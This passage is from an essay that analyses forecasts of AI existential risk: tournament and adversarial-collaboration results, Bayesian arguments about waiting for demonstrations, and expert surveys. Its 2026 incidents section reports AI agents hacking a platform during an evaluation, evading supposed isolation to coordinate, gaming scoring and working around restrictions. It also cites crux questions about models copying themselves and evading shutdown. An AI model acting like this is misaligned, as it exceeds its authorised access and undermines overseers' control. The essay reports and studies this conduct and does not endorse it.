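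Ezra Karger, one of the organisers, said in an interview with Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, that the first-stage medians were 6% for the AI experts and 0.5% for the superforecasters. The gap shrank from 5.5 percentage points to 2.6 only because the experts lowered their estimates. The superforecasters lowered theirs too, which on its own would have widened the gap. Karger thought that news about AI safety during those months might explain the experts' change as well as persuasion could. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, so some of the change may reflect who stayed.

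Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, the version published in the *International Journal of Forecasting*, conclude that neither side materially changed the other's views. Still, both groups gave AI the largest share when the organisers asked how they would divide an extra $10,000 or 100 new researchers among the dangers.

### Eleven sceptics and eleven worriers

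Several participants thought the tournament had involved too little real discussion. In comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, one recalled spending about 90 minutes on a single forecast and often waiting more than a week for feedback, by which time the details had faded from memory. Another had wanted video calls to discuss disagreements in depth.

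In April and May 2023 the institute tried again with 22 people. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) describes this eight-week adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree and what evidence would change their minds. The eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, had put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% in the tournament and had given good reasons. The eleven concerned participants were AI safety researchers and well-informed generalists whom the organisers expected to put it above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, recommended some of them.

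The organisers chose people because they disagreed, so the gap between the groups can't show how common either view is. People who hold a strong view and defend it well may also be harder to persuade than someone undecided, so the results can't show how eight weeks of debate would affect an ordinary reader.

Before starting, the sceptics read a series of essays by Holden Karnofsky on why this century may be the most important in history. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

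Participants forecast the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. That meant human extinction, or a collapse that kept either the population below one million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. The concerned group's median forecast fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The debate contributed little even to this small convergence. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them said it was because governments or the public were taking AI more seriously than they had expected. One of those three went from 60% to 30%. Only one of the six gave a reason that might have come from the debate, which was a better understanding of how often other species died out after humans arose. Five sceptics raised their forecasts and four lowered them, and the group's average fell even though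 its median rose.

The strict definition explains only part of the gap. The concerned group's median probability of AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years was 32%, while the sceptics' was 1%.

Rosenberg and colleagues considered four explanations for the disagreement: that the groups hadn't understood each other, that they expected different things by 2030, that they expected different things in the long run, and that they disagreed about more than AI.

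### Understanding without agreeing

At the end of the project, each participant listed the three best arguments on each side. The sceptics said that many things would have to go wrong, that killing everyone is hard, that the case for danger rests on theory without real examples, and that people would probably learn to control AI. The concerned participants listed all of these for the sceptics' side. The sceptics also listed most of the concerned group's arguments: progress is fast, alignment is difficult, past frequencies are a poor guide to something unprecedented, very different AI systems may seek power for similar reasons, and competition may make developers careless.

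The sceptics' version of the concerned group's case left out one of its arguments, that many things would have to go right for humanity to survive, as a reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary noticed. Some participants on each side still complained of being misunderstood, and Rosenberg and colleagues themselves judged how similar the lists were. They call the evidence against misunderstanding "moderate" in one place and "strong" in another. "Moderate" seems fairer, since people can recite an argument without appreciating its force.

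Still, the debate is much better evidence than a test of vocabulary. Field's survey found that many doubters didn't know the term "instrumental convergence". The sceptics in the debate could explain the idea and had questioned specialists about it, yet their estimates stayed near 0.1%. At least for people like them, ignorance of the arguments can't be the main reason for low concern.

### How much a crux is worth

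If the groups disagreed because they expected different things in the next few years, finding out what happens should bring their views together. Participants and organisers came up with about 250 possible cruxes, nearly all of which would be settled by 2030. For 33 of them, participants spent up to ten minutes estimating how likely the event was and how likely a catastrophe would be if the event happened. They spent about an hour on each of four more detailed questions.

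Rosenberg and colleagues scored each question in two ways. One score, value of information, is how much a person can expect the answer to change her forecast, counting both the size of each possible change and its probability. A question about a shocking event therefore scores low if she thinks the event will almost certainly not occur. Suppose Alice gives catastrophe a 20% chance and thinks there is a 35% chance that AI will show by 2030 that it can copy itself and avoid shutdown. If it does, she will raise her forecast of catastrophe to 28%, and if it doesn't, she will lower it to 15.7%. On the logarithmic scale the researchers used, this question is worth about 2% of what Alice would learn by finding out for certain whether the catastrophe would happen. The concerned group's best questions scored about the same.

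The value of discrimination measures how much closer two people can expect their views to be once they know the answer to a question. The question that scored highest was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models could work out how to replicate on their own, acquire resources and evade deactivation.

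Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate the result with the middle one of the 121 possible pairings of a sceptic with a concerned participant. They call the sceptic Blake and the concerned participant Yael.

| | Blake | Yael |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe by 2100 | 0.20% | 22.9% |
| Chance of the finding | 15% | 31.5% |
| Catastrophe if the finding is made | 0.22% | 30.5% |
| Catastrophe if it isn't | 0.196% | 19.4% |

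They start 22.7 points apart. The finding would widen the gap to about 30 points, and its absence would narrow it to about 19. Combining their two estimates gives the finding a 22% chance, so the gap should shrink by about one point on average, or roughly 5%.

The gap shrinks only because Blake and Yael disagree about how likely the finding is. A coherent person expects her forecast to stay the same on average, so if both had given the finding the same probability, neither could expect the gap in percentage points to narrow. Yael gives the finding a 31.5% chance, but the combined probability is 22%, which makes reassurance more likely than she thinks. The groups are therefore most likely to converge because nothing alarming happens and the concerned participants become slightly less worried.

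A low starting estimate also limits how much any crux can be expected to change a forecast. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can't consistently expect more than a 10% chance of ever raising that estimate above 1%. The years before 2030 also make up less than a tenth of the time to 2100. Rosenberg and colleagues tested the questions one at a time, so several surprises together might have an effect much larger than 5%. They may also have missed better questions, and with so few participants they couldn't reliably rank most of the ones they had.

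The table gives each group's median answers for some of the events. Before considering any of them, the medians were 25% and 0.10%.

| Event by 2030 | Its probability (concerned / sceptics) | Concerned forecast if it happens | Sceptics' forecast if it happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR or a similar group reports the dangerous abilities | 25% / 1% | 25% | 1% |
| AI kills large and growing numbers in two separate events | 5% / 0.25% | 17% | 1.3% |
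| The median superforecaster gives AI extinction at least 5% | 30% / 5% | 28% | 1% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates | 20% / 3% | 6% | 0.10% |
| Experts agree on a theoretical solution to alignment | 5% / 5% | 2% | 0.10% |
| Two major powers fight a declared war for a year | 11.5% / 2% | 40% | 0.20% |

The METR finding would raise the sceptics' estimate tenfold, from 0.1% to 1%, which is a large response to a single report but still leaves the estimate low. Two independent findings of that strength would raise it to about 9%, and three to about 50%, though real findings about the same kind of AI would not be fully independent. Progress in ability alone would have much less effect. If AI solved novel mathematical problems, for example, the sceptics' median would be 0.12%.

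People may not react as they predict, however. The concerned participants often said that new AI policies would hardly change their forecasts, but some then changed them because policymakers were paying attention to AI. When they spent ten minutes on the question about AI killing people in two events, their median forecast after such events was 37%. When they spent an hour on a more detailed version, the median was 17%, lower than their starting forecast, and individual answers ranged from 6% to 90%. The sceptics' promise to respond to demonstrations is therefore informative, but the 1% is a prediction rather than a measurement.

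### A disagreement about dates

The groups agreed about more of the distant future than their headline numbers suggest. Both thought it likely that by 2100 AI would outperform humans at the thinking required in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. The sceptics gave this a 90% chance and the concerned participants 88%. But they disagreed about when AI would replace humanity as the main force shaping the future. The median concerned participant said 2045 and the median sceptic said 2450, with three of the eleven sceptics saying never.

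At a participant's suggestion, the organisers also asked about a broader set of bad outcomes: extinction, a halving of the population because of AI, or a severe fall in human well-being.

| Period | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Never in this period | 60% | 70% |

Over a thousand years, the groups put the chance of such an outcome at about 40% and 30%. Rosenberg and colleagues take this as substantial evidence that the groups disagree less over longer periods. But this question also covers a broader outcome, which includes disasters that humanity would survive, and much of the agreement comes from that change. Even for the period before 2100, the concerned group's estimate for the broader outcome is less than five times the sceptics', whereas its estimate for existential catastrophe was more than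 150 times theirs.

The tournament offers a cleaner comparison because its final survey covered only extinction. Assuming that AGI arrived by 2070, superforecasters gave a 1% chance of extinction by 2100 and 3% by 2200, while AI experts gave 6% and 7%. Even with the same assumption about AGI, the two groups' estimates differed sixfold for 2100, but only a little over twofold for 2200. The superforecasters seem to expect a long delay between powerful AI and any AI that could kill everyone.

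The sceptics in the collaboration gave several reasons for that delay. They thought some important tasks would still need people, as happened with self-driving cars, and that robots would lag behind software. They also gave a 20% chance that people would build powerful AI by 2100 but not use it widely, compared with the concerned group's 4%. These are doubts about particular premises, and evidence about robots or the spread of AI through the economy could strengthen or weaken them.

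### Which claim is extraordinary?

Both groups accepted that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence. The sceptics thought it extraordinary to claim that humans would die out within decades after surviving for hundreds of thousands of years, while the concerned participants thought it extraordinary to claim that humans would keep thriving alongside something much smarter than themselves.

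The sceptics distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. "Whenever theory hits reality, reality usually overwhelms theory," Blake said on one of the calls. In the final survey, three sceptics said their main disagreement with the other side was about the long chain of events needed for extinction. The concerned participants gave such arguments more weight and thought the past was a poor guide to such a new technology.

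Teshi, a concerned participant, noticed that the sceptics were multiplying the probabilities of the steps to extinction, while Teshi and others were multiplying the probabilities of the steps to survival, as Soares had done in his dispute with Carlsmith. A sceptic who rejects the concerned group's reasoning because it has many steps therefore has to examine the steps in her own reasoning too.

### Why so little changed

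*Forecasting existential risks* (Karger 2023), the working paper on the tournament, says the most puzzling scientific question is why forecasters with money at stake didn't converge after exchanging millions of words. The journal version suggests that participants may have looked for evidence that confirmed their views, and done so more freely on distant questions, where nobody would soon prove them wrong. Karger and colleagues found that the people most worried about AI made extreme long-range forecasts but not short-range ones. Those people also overestimated how worried others were.

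This evidence also fits other explanations. Someone who sincerely expects AI to become dangerous only when it is much more capable will also make ordinary forecasts for the next two years and alarming ones for 2100. People may overestimate how worried others are because they spend time with like-minded colleagues. The pattern concerns only the worried side, although the superforecasters moved no closer to the experts.

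People who start with different beliefs can still disagree after reasoning well about the same evidence. If both sides interpret the evidence in the same way, it multiplies their odds by the same number, so the ratio between their odds doesn't change. At the end of the collaboration, the concerned group's odds of catastrophe were about 200 times the sceptics'. Evidence strong enough to multiply everybody's odds by 1,000 would raise the sceptics' probability to about 55% and the concerned group's to 99.6%. Debate was unlikely to have such a large effect, because it mostly supplied arguments that the participants already knew or could have expected. But a thoughtful opponent's opinion is itself some evidence, and ignoring it completely makes sense only for someone with a reason to distrust that opponent's judgment.

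Loyalty to one's own group might explain that distrust. A tournament participant blamed strong team identities for "tribal stubbornness". In the collaboration, the most informative question about 2030 for each group was whether people like themselves had changed their minds. If leading alignment researchers halved their estimates, the median concerned participant's estimate would drop to 6%, but seven of the nine sceptics who answered wouldn't change theirs at all. Rosenberg and colleagues think trust is a more likely explanation than conformity, since participants assumed that their peers would change their minds only for good reasons. One sceptic said of the alignment researchers that "it would in reality depend on why they are changing their mind". That answer is sensible, but someone motivated by group loyalty could also give it.

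Anchoring, the tendency to stay near a number one has just seen, clearly affects such estimates. In a survey of several hundred members of the public, the median chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was 2%. When the organisers showed the same people a list of known small probabilities, the median fell to one in 30 million. Several people in a follow-up survey chose the lowest figure on the list. As of 2024, Karger's team hadn't tested the effect of such a list on experts or superforecasters, who may be harder to sway.

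Figures in background reading may also have anchored the participants' forecasts. Some experts in the tournament based their forecasts on a book by the philosopher Toby Ord, who put the risk of existential catastrophe from AI at 10% over the next century. But if both groups saw the same numbers, anchoring should have drawn their forecasts together. Superforecasters dismissed Ord's figure as one philosopher's opinion, and the sceptics in the collaboration spent eight weeks among people with double-digit estimates and still ended at 0.12%. So although anchoring is a good reason to doubt the exact level of all these forecasts, it is a poor explanation for the gap between the groups.

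The sceptics may also have been right to distrust the arguments. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary argued that if a long argument fails to persuade intelligent people with good forecasting records, that is a strong sign that it isn't good enough. Another replied that anyone predicting a break with the past has to rely on theory, because the historical record can't support the prediction. Both points have some merit, but the superforecasters earned their records mostly on questions about the next two years. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* also found that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall on the tournament's short-range questions.

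Distrust of long arguments can't by itself justify the sceptics' estimate either. If the concerned group's reasoning implies a 20% risk, a sceptic who ends at 0.12% can give that reasoning at most a 0.6% chance of being sound. Someone who has often seen long arguments fail might reasonably give a new one a 5% chance, but that would put the risk at 1% or more. To go as low as 0.6%, a sceptic needs evidence against this particular conclusion. Her best candidates are her claims that killing everyone is very hard and that powerful AI will spread slowly.

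## Waiting for demonstrations before believing

The sceptics in the eight-week debate hardly changed their estimates, but by their own account their median estimate would rise tenfold if METR or a similar group reported that leading AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and evade shutdown. Many people hold a looser version of this position, in which they can't fault the argument but will believe its conclusion when something happens. Waiting for evidence in this way can be reasonable, but a person who does so is predicting what she will believe later, and that prediction limits what she can consistently believe now.

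### What tomorrow's opinion implies about today's

Let H be the catastrophe and D a demonstration that may happen in the next five years. The catastrophe's total probability comes from two cases, one with the demonstration and one without:

P(H) = P(D) × P(H | D) + P(not-D) × P(H | not-D).

If a person updates by Bayes' rule, her credence in H will be P(H | D) if she sees the demonstration and P(H | not-D) if five years pass without it. So her credence today must equal the average of those two credences, weighted by how likely she thinks each outcome is.

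Suppose she says her credence in the catastrophe is now 5%, but sees a 30% chance of a demonstration that would raise it to 20%. Then 5% is too low, because her credence today should equal the average of her possible later credences, weighted by their probability. If five years without a demonstration would leave her at 5%, that average is 0.3 × 20% + 0.7 × 5%, or 9.5%. Even if those years would convince her that the catastrophe was impossible, which they rarely would, the average would be 6%.

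| Chance of the demonstration | Credence today, if its absence would leave her at 0% | at 2% | at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2% | 3.8% | 6.5% |
| 30% | 6% | 7.4% | 9.5% |
| 60% | 12% | 12.8% | 14% |
| 90% | 18% | 18.2% | 18.5% |

She can keep the 5% if she decides that the demonstration is at most 25% likely, or that it would raise her credence to no more than 16.7%. The rule shows only that her numbers conflict, so she has to work out which of them is wrong.

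If she doesn't resolve the clash, a bookmaker who knows nothing about AI can take money from her. Since she puts the risk at 5% today, she must put it no higher than 16.7% if the demonstration happens. So she will sell him, for $17, a ticket that pays $100 if the catastrophe occurs, with the sale taking effect only if the demonstration happens. If it does, her credence rises to 20%, so she considers $20 a fair price and buys the ticket back at a $3 loss. He also offers a side bet, at odds she considers fair, in which she wins $2.10 if the demonstration happens and loses 90 cents if it doesn't. Either way she loses 90 cents, and the bets are settled without waiting to see whether the catastrophe occurs.

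The rule allows her to predict which way her opinion will move. In the 2023 essay *Predictable Updating About AI Risk*, Carlsmith imagines someone who is 99% sure that a candidate has won an election and is about to open the newspaper. She should be 99% sure that her credence will go up. But the likely rise is only one percentage point, and the 1% chance of a fall to zero balances it exactly.

There is also a limit on how likely she can consider a large rise. If her credence is c and the chance that it will grow x-fold is p, that possibility alone contributes p × x × c to the average. The total can't exceed c, so p can't exceed 1/x. For example, she can give at most a 50% chance to her credence ever doubling. Carlsmith applies this to David Thorstad's estimate of one in five million, which leaves at most a one-in-10,000 chance of ever reaching 0.2%. The same limit applies to people who are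 nearly certain of disaster, so someone at 99.99% can give at most a 1% chance to ever dropping to 99%.

### Convinced in the head, surprised in the gut

Carlsmith wrote the essay after the release of GPT-4 had made many people more worried about AI. Some hadn't expected such a capable model so soon, so they had learned something. Others had expected AI to improve quickly and became more worried anyway when it did. Carlsmith thought this second reaction would recur with each new model unless people worked out beforehand how worried they would be.

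He gives an example with GPT-6, an imaginary model at the time. Suppose a person thinks GPT-6 is 80% likely to be "scary smart", and that her credence in catastrophe will be 50% if it is and 10% if it isn't. Her credence today should be 42%. But GPT-6 is far off and hard for her to picture, so when asked, she puts the chance that it will be scary smart at only 20%, which gives her an overall credence of 18%. When the model comes out and is as smart as she expected, her credence rises to 50%.

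Carlsmith had made this mistake himself. In his 2021 report, he gave a 5% chance of catastrophe and a 65% chance that people would be able to build the dangerous kind of system by 2070. These figures implied that if such systems arrived, he would be about 92% confident that things would be all right. On reflection, he expected to be much more frightened than that when facing machines that surpassed people in science, strategy and persuasion. Partly for this reason, he soon more than doubled his estimate of the chance of catastrophe.

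Like Clara, Carlsmith had for years accepted the argument without feeling that it was about the real world. When he asked a colleague how to picture an AI killing people, the colleague said "whirling knives". At first he took his lack of fear as a sign that the argument might be wrong. He came to trust that sign less, partly because people can know that they will die and still be shocked when a doctor shows them the scans. He also noticed that his feelings changed when he saw things he already expected. A friend had remarked that programmers would soon put intelligent agents into simulated worlds, and Carlsmith had agreed. When a paper describing 25 such agents appeared months later, he felt more inclined to believe that he was living in a simulation.

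These cases show that feelings can lag behind knowledge, but not that a calm person should be more afraid, since people also feel calm about dangers that don't exist. If she would feel equally calm whether or not the argument was right, her calm has a likelihood ratio of 1, and she should not count it as evidence for or against the argument.

### When waiting is reasonable

A later opinion can be worse than an earlier one. Carlsmith gives the example of a woman with a phobia of flying who knows that she will think a crash much more likely once she is on the plane. She shouldn't raise her estimate now to match. The rule of matching an expected future credence applies only when the person expects to reach that credence by learning something. Someone who expects a demonstration to raise their credence should therefore ask what they would learn from it. If they would learn nothing, either their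 present credence is too low or their future fear will be excessive. Carlsmith mostly trusts his future self, who will have seen more, but adds that he has to trust that self equally if it turns out to be calmer.

Someone can also expect to become more worried without having made any mistake. In an example that Carlsmith credits to Katja Grace, who leads the AI Impacts surveys, a person in a boat is 80% sure that there is a waterfall two miles ahead. If there isn't, she will see a sign after one mile telling her so. Any waterfall has a 10% chance of being big enough to kill her, so her risk of death is 8%. She is 80% sure that she will see no sign and that her estimate will then rise to 10%. A person who thinks advanced AI is likely to arrive, but only slightly dangerous if it does, is in the same position. Her worry should grow a little as AI advances. But if the woman in the boat puts her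 risk at 50% after the first mile, the missing sign can't be the reason, because she already knew it should raise her estimate only to 10%.

Without a structure like this, a sceptic should usually expect to become calmer. If she is 95% sure that there will be no catastrophe, she should expect most of the evidence she finds to be reassuring. If she repeatedly becomes more worried instead, that suggests her initial estimate of the risk was too low. Worriers must also update in both directions. Suppose a man at 40% thinks there is a 50% chance of a demonstration, which would raise his credence to 50%. Its absence must then lower his credence to 30%. Carlsmith recalls a worrier who offered to accept empirical arguments for concern but only theoretical ones for comfort, and rightly says that evidence doesn't work that way.

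The higher the chance of disaster a theory predicts, the more an uneventful period counts against it. Astral Codex Ten's *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument* illustrates this with the case of sending weapons to Ukraine. Suppose one theory gives each new type of weapon a 2% chance of provoking a nuclear strike, and another gives it no chance. If the theories start at even odds, three new weapons without a strike lower the credence in the dangerous one only to 48.5%. If that theory had predicted a 30% chance each time, the credence would have fallen to about 26%. Similarly, after several AI models are released without a disaster, a forecaster who warned that they would probably cause one has lost much more credibility than one who gave each of them a 2% chance.

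Choosing a good demonstration beforehand is hard. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) describes a survey by Field, Douglas and Krueger in which 14 of 25 AI researchers ranked automated AI research as a serious or primary risk. Researchers doubted that anyone could define useful red lines for it. One said that "the more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the runaway progress that people worry about. A person waiting for a demonstration has the same problem. She can always say that a vague demonstration hasn't happened yet, but a precise one may happen without telling her much.

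She can at least write down what she would conclude from several possible results before she knows which will occur. METR (2025) tried this with eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters. It asked them, for example, how likely AI progress would be to more than triple in speed if AI matched top human researchers on a range of AI research tasks by 2027.

These calculations are no reason to go back towards a careless old estimate. Suppose someone carelessly said 0.1% last year and now thinks 10% is right. Her old estimate implied at most a 1% chance of such a rise, but Carlsmith's advice is to say "oops" and use the better estimate.

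### Repeated surprises in the same direction

By 2025, 38 of the 172 questions in the 2022 persuasion tournament had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the probabilities that each group of forecasters had given to the AI progress that occurred, which show whether they had allowed for it.

| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Experts |
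|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Superforecasters and experts both underestimated AI, superforecasters more so. If the four results were independent, together they would favour the experts' forecasts by a factor of about 65. They probably aren't, because the rapid improvement of language models explains all four. Each result alone gives a factor of between two and four, which is a safer estimate.

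Experts did worse on climate technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Experts also predicted almost twice as much capture of carbon dioxide from the air as superforecasters did, and both groups' figures were more than 30 times too high. So the experts may have done well on AI partly because they tend to expect fast technological progress in general, and AI did progress quickly.

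The two groups were almost equally accurate over all 38 questions. Short-range accuracy was also almost uncorrelated with estimates of long-range risk, so the results don't favour either side's view of extinction. But they are a weak test of those views. Many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, which is partly why a simple rule that predicted no change beat the individual forecasters. A person can also be right about AI's test scores and wrong about whether it will seek power.

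A more worried group did better on AI progress. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, three-quarters of the forecasters saw more than a 10% chance that AI able to outperform people at everything would lead to something as bad as extinction. The group's median forecasts for tests related to AI research in 2025 were mostly accurate. This undermines the idea that worried people simply exaggerate what AI can do, but it is little evidence for or against their estimates of catastrophe.

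Experts have also kept underestimating AI progress. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert predicted that the best AI would score 14% on a hard programming test in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The institute concluded from results published after the survey closed that this was a substantial underestimate. In 2023, AI researchers thought AI would need about 27 years to have an even chance of solving a long-standing mathematics problem such as a Millennium Prize problem. Three years later, in November 2026, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified an AI-written proof of one of those problems, the Riemann hypothesis.

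One such surprise proves little, since unlikely things happen. A long run of surprises in the same direction suggests that people are revising their forecasts only enough to match the latest result. Stephanie Chan, a research scientist at Google, wrote in 2026 that the speed of progress kept surprising her "no matter how often I update my predictions". Someone who notices this pattern should raise her forecast of AI progress before the next surprise. How much this should change her credence in catastrophe depends on how much of her doubt was about progress.

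### AI researchers' estimates since 2016

The AI Impacts surveys are the longest record of researchers' opinions. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 round, which 2,778 researchers answered, and compares it with the 2016 and 2022 rounds. It defines "high-level machine intelligence" as unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

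| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year by which it has a 50% chance of being feasible | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| Median chance that its long-run impact is extremely bad ("e.g. human extinction") | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Median chance that future AI advances cause extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | not asked | 5% | 5% |
| Median chance that human inability to control AI causes it | not asked | 10% | 10% |

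Between the 2022 and 2023 rounds, OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4, and the expected date moved 13 years closer. The median estimates of disaster didn't change, but the mean for extremely bad outcomes fell from 14% to 9%. The researchers answered the question about long-run impact on the assumption that such machines would exist at some point, and the questions about extinction had no deadline in 2022. An earlier arrival need not change either answer, so these results don't show that the researchers ignored what had happened. An earlier arrival should have raised estimates of catastrophe by a fixed date, but Grace and colleagues asked about the next 100 years only in 2023, when the median was again 5%.

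Opinions may also have changed without moving the medians, because people tend to pick round numbers when asked for a small probability. The wording of the question affected the answers more than anything that happened between the rounds. Extinction through losing control of AI can't be more likely than extinction from AI by any route, yet its median was twice as high. Different people answered the two questions, and naming a specific route seems to have raised their estimates, as it did with doctors and their diagnoses.

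Only 15% of the researchers contacted took part in 2023, but the invitation didn't mention risk. Grace (2025) adds in *FAQ* that the median answer was also 5% among respondents who had thought little or very little about the social impact of such machines. So a few deeply worried respondents can't account for that figure. Grace ran a fourth round in 2024 and described its results as "coming soon" in October 2025. In November 2026, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) still used the 2023 answers as its benchmark for human researchers.

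### A panel that answers more than once

AI Impacts mostly questions new people in each survey, so its results can't show whether anyone changed their mind. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which the Forecasting Research Institute started in 2025, repeatedly surveys the same AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists, superforecasters and members of the public. Its eighth wave, in April and May 2026, repeated a question from nine months earlier about how much AI will have changed society by 2040. Respondents answered on a scale devised by Nate Silver, on which 7 is a technology of the decade (like credit cards), 8 is one of the century (like electricity), and 9 is one of the millennium (like agriculture).

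According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), 264 experts and superforecasters answered both times. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' rose from 7.50 to 7.89. Nine months of events therefore halved the gap between the groups, whereas months of debate in 2022 and 2023 had left their estimates of catastrophe far apart. But about 74% of individuals stayed within one point of their first answer, while 15% went up by more than a point and 11% went down by more than a point.

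This scale measures the size of AI's effects, whether good or bad, so a person can move from 7 to 9 without becoming more afraid of extinction. Seventy percent of superforecasters expected AI's overall impact on the United States over the next 20 years to be positive.

The ninth wave, in May and June 2026, included direct questions about catastrophe. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) defines catastrophe as AI killing, within a five-year period, more than a tenth of the people alive at its start. The table gives the median expert's estimates for two scenarios. In the slow scenario, AI is still only a capable assistant to human workers in 2030. In the rapid scenario, it matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical tasks.

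| AI catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The averaging rule uses conditional estimates like these. If an expert agrees with the last row, considers the two scenarios equally likely, and ignores anything in between, her credence in a catastrophe by 2100 should already be 6%. She would be making Carlsmith's mistake if she stayed at 2% until rapid progress arrived.

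The institute's summary omits the superforecasters' median for this question but reports one for a smaller disaster, in which AI kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050. The superforecasters' median was 70%, and the experts' was 62%. Such a disaster should therefore do little to raise most superforecasters' estimates of the risk of extinction. If a superforecaster gives the disaster a 70% chance and extinction from AI by 2100 a 0.38% chance, which was the superforecasters' median in the tournament, seeing the disaster happen could raise the extinction estimate to 0.54% at most.

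Comparing different panels is risky, even when their questions look alike.

| Who answered | What they estimated | Median |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment, with no deadline | 5% |
| AI experts in the tournament, 2022 | AI kills over 10% of people within five years, by 2100 | 12% |
| Experts on the longitudinal panel, 2026 | The same, given slow or rapid progress | 2% or 10% |
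| Audience at a Harvard event on AI risk | Nearly the same as the 2023 researchers | 40–60% |

The second and third rows are weak evidence that expert concern has fallen since 2022, because the institute recruited different people for the second group and asked them to assume a particular speed of progress. The Harvard audience's answers were much higher than the researchers', and *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) says one likely reason is that the audience had chosen to attend an event about the danger.

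A short summary can misstate the question a survey asked. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025) said that the average expert gave a 23% chance of rapid progress by 2030. A reader objected that this misreported the answers, because participants had been predicting what share of the panel would choose each scenario as the closest to reality. Someone certain that progress will be moderate may still expect 23% of the panel to call it rapid.

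### What the 2026 incidents support

Both waves closed before July 2026, so they can't measure how that summer's incidents affected opinion. During a cybersecurity evaluation that month, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. In October, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, usually by working around a restriction instead of stopping. In *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*, Hendrix (2026) mentions a similar intrusion by a Meta agent.

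The incidents strongly support the premise that developers can end up with misaligned AI systems, at least in the weak sense of systems that act against their developers' intentions. They also show that agents can cooperate in ways nobody authorised, and that a developer can wrongly believe it has isolated them. The sceptics' complaint in the eight-week debate, that the case for danger rested on theory without real examples, no longer applies to these premises.

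The incidents don't settle whether such systems would try to take lasting power from humanity. METR found that the agents' main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation was scored. If the argument about power-seeking is right, we should expect agents to break rules to do well on a test, but a careless system with no further ambitions would do the same. The agents were also already taking part in a hacking exercise, so their hacking is weaker evidence about how they behave elsewhere. Suppose someone gives a 10% chance to the premise that advanced AI would seek power. If they think the incidents were twice as likely if the premise is true as if it is false, they should raise that to about 18%. If they think the incidents were equally likely either way, they shouldn't change it at all.

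The incidents also don't show whether people will correct such faults in time. Anthropic called the impact of its own incidents minimal and suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations, the sort of response Carlsmith thought might prevent a larger disaster. Hendrix reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and other industry leaders called for a more moderate pace after the incidents, and that the Trump administration rejected a slowdown. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* points out that recent incidents involved unreleased models, so rules that apply only at release would not have covered them.

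The incidents don't meet the most informative crux that Rosenberg and colleagues identified, which was a finding that leading models could copy themselves and evade shutdown. METR's report on the July break-in describes unauthorised access and coordination, which are relevant, but it doesn't reach that conclusion. Another crux, that AI kills large and growing numbers of people in two separate events, involves much greater harm than METR or Anthropic reported. AI has now solved major open problems in mathematics, which seems to settle a less important question. The sceptics had said that this would raise their median only from 0.10% to 0.12%, so remaining sceptical is consistent with what they said.

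Individual researchers have reacted more strongly. In *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, Chivers (2026) reports that Paul Christiano, who helped develop the debate method, now sees a "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term. Christiano's opinion carries weight because he has worked on the problem for years. But journalists report striking statements and seldom interview people who haven't changed their minds, so a few statements like his can't show how opinion has changed overall.

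### Willingness to act

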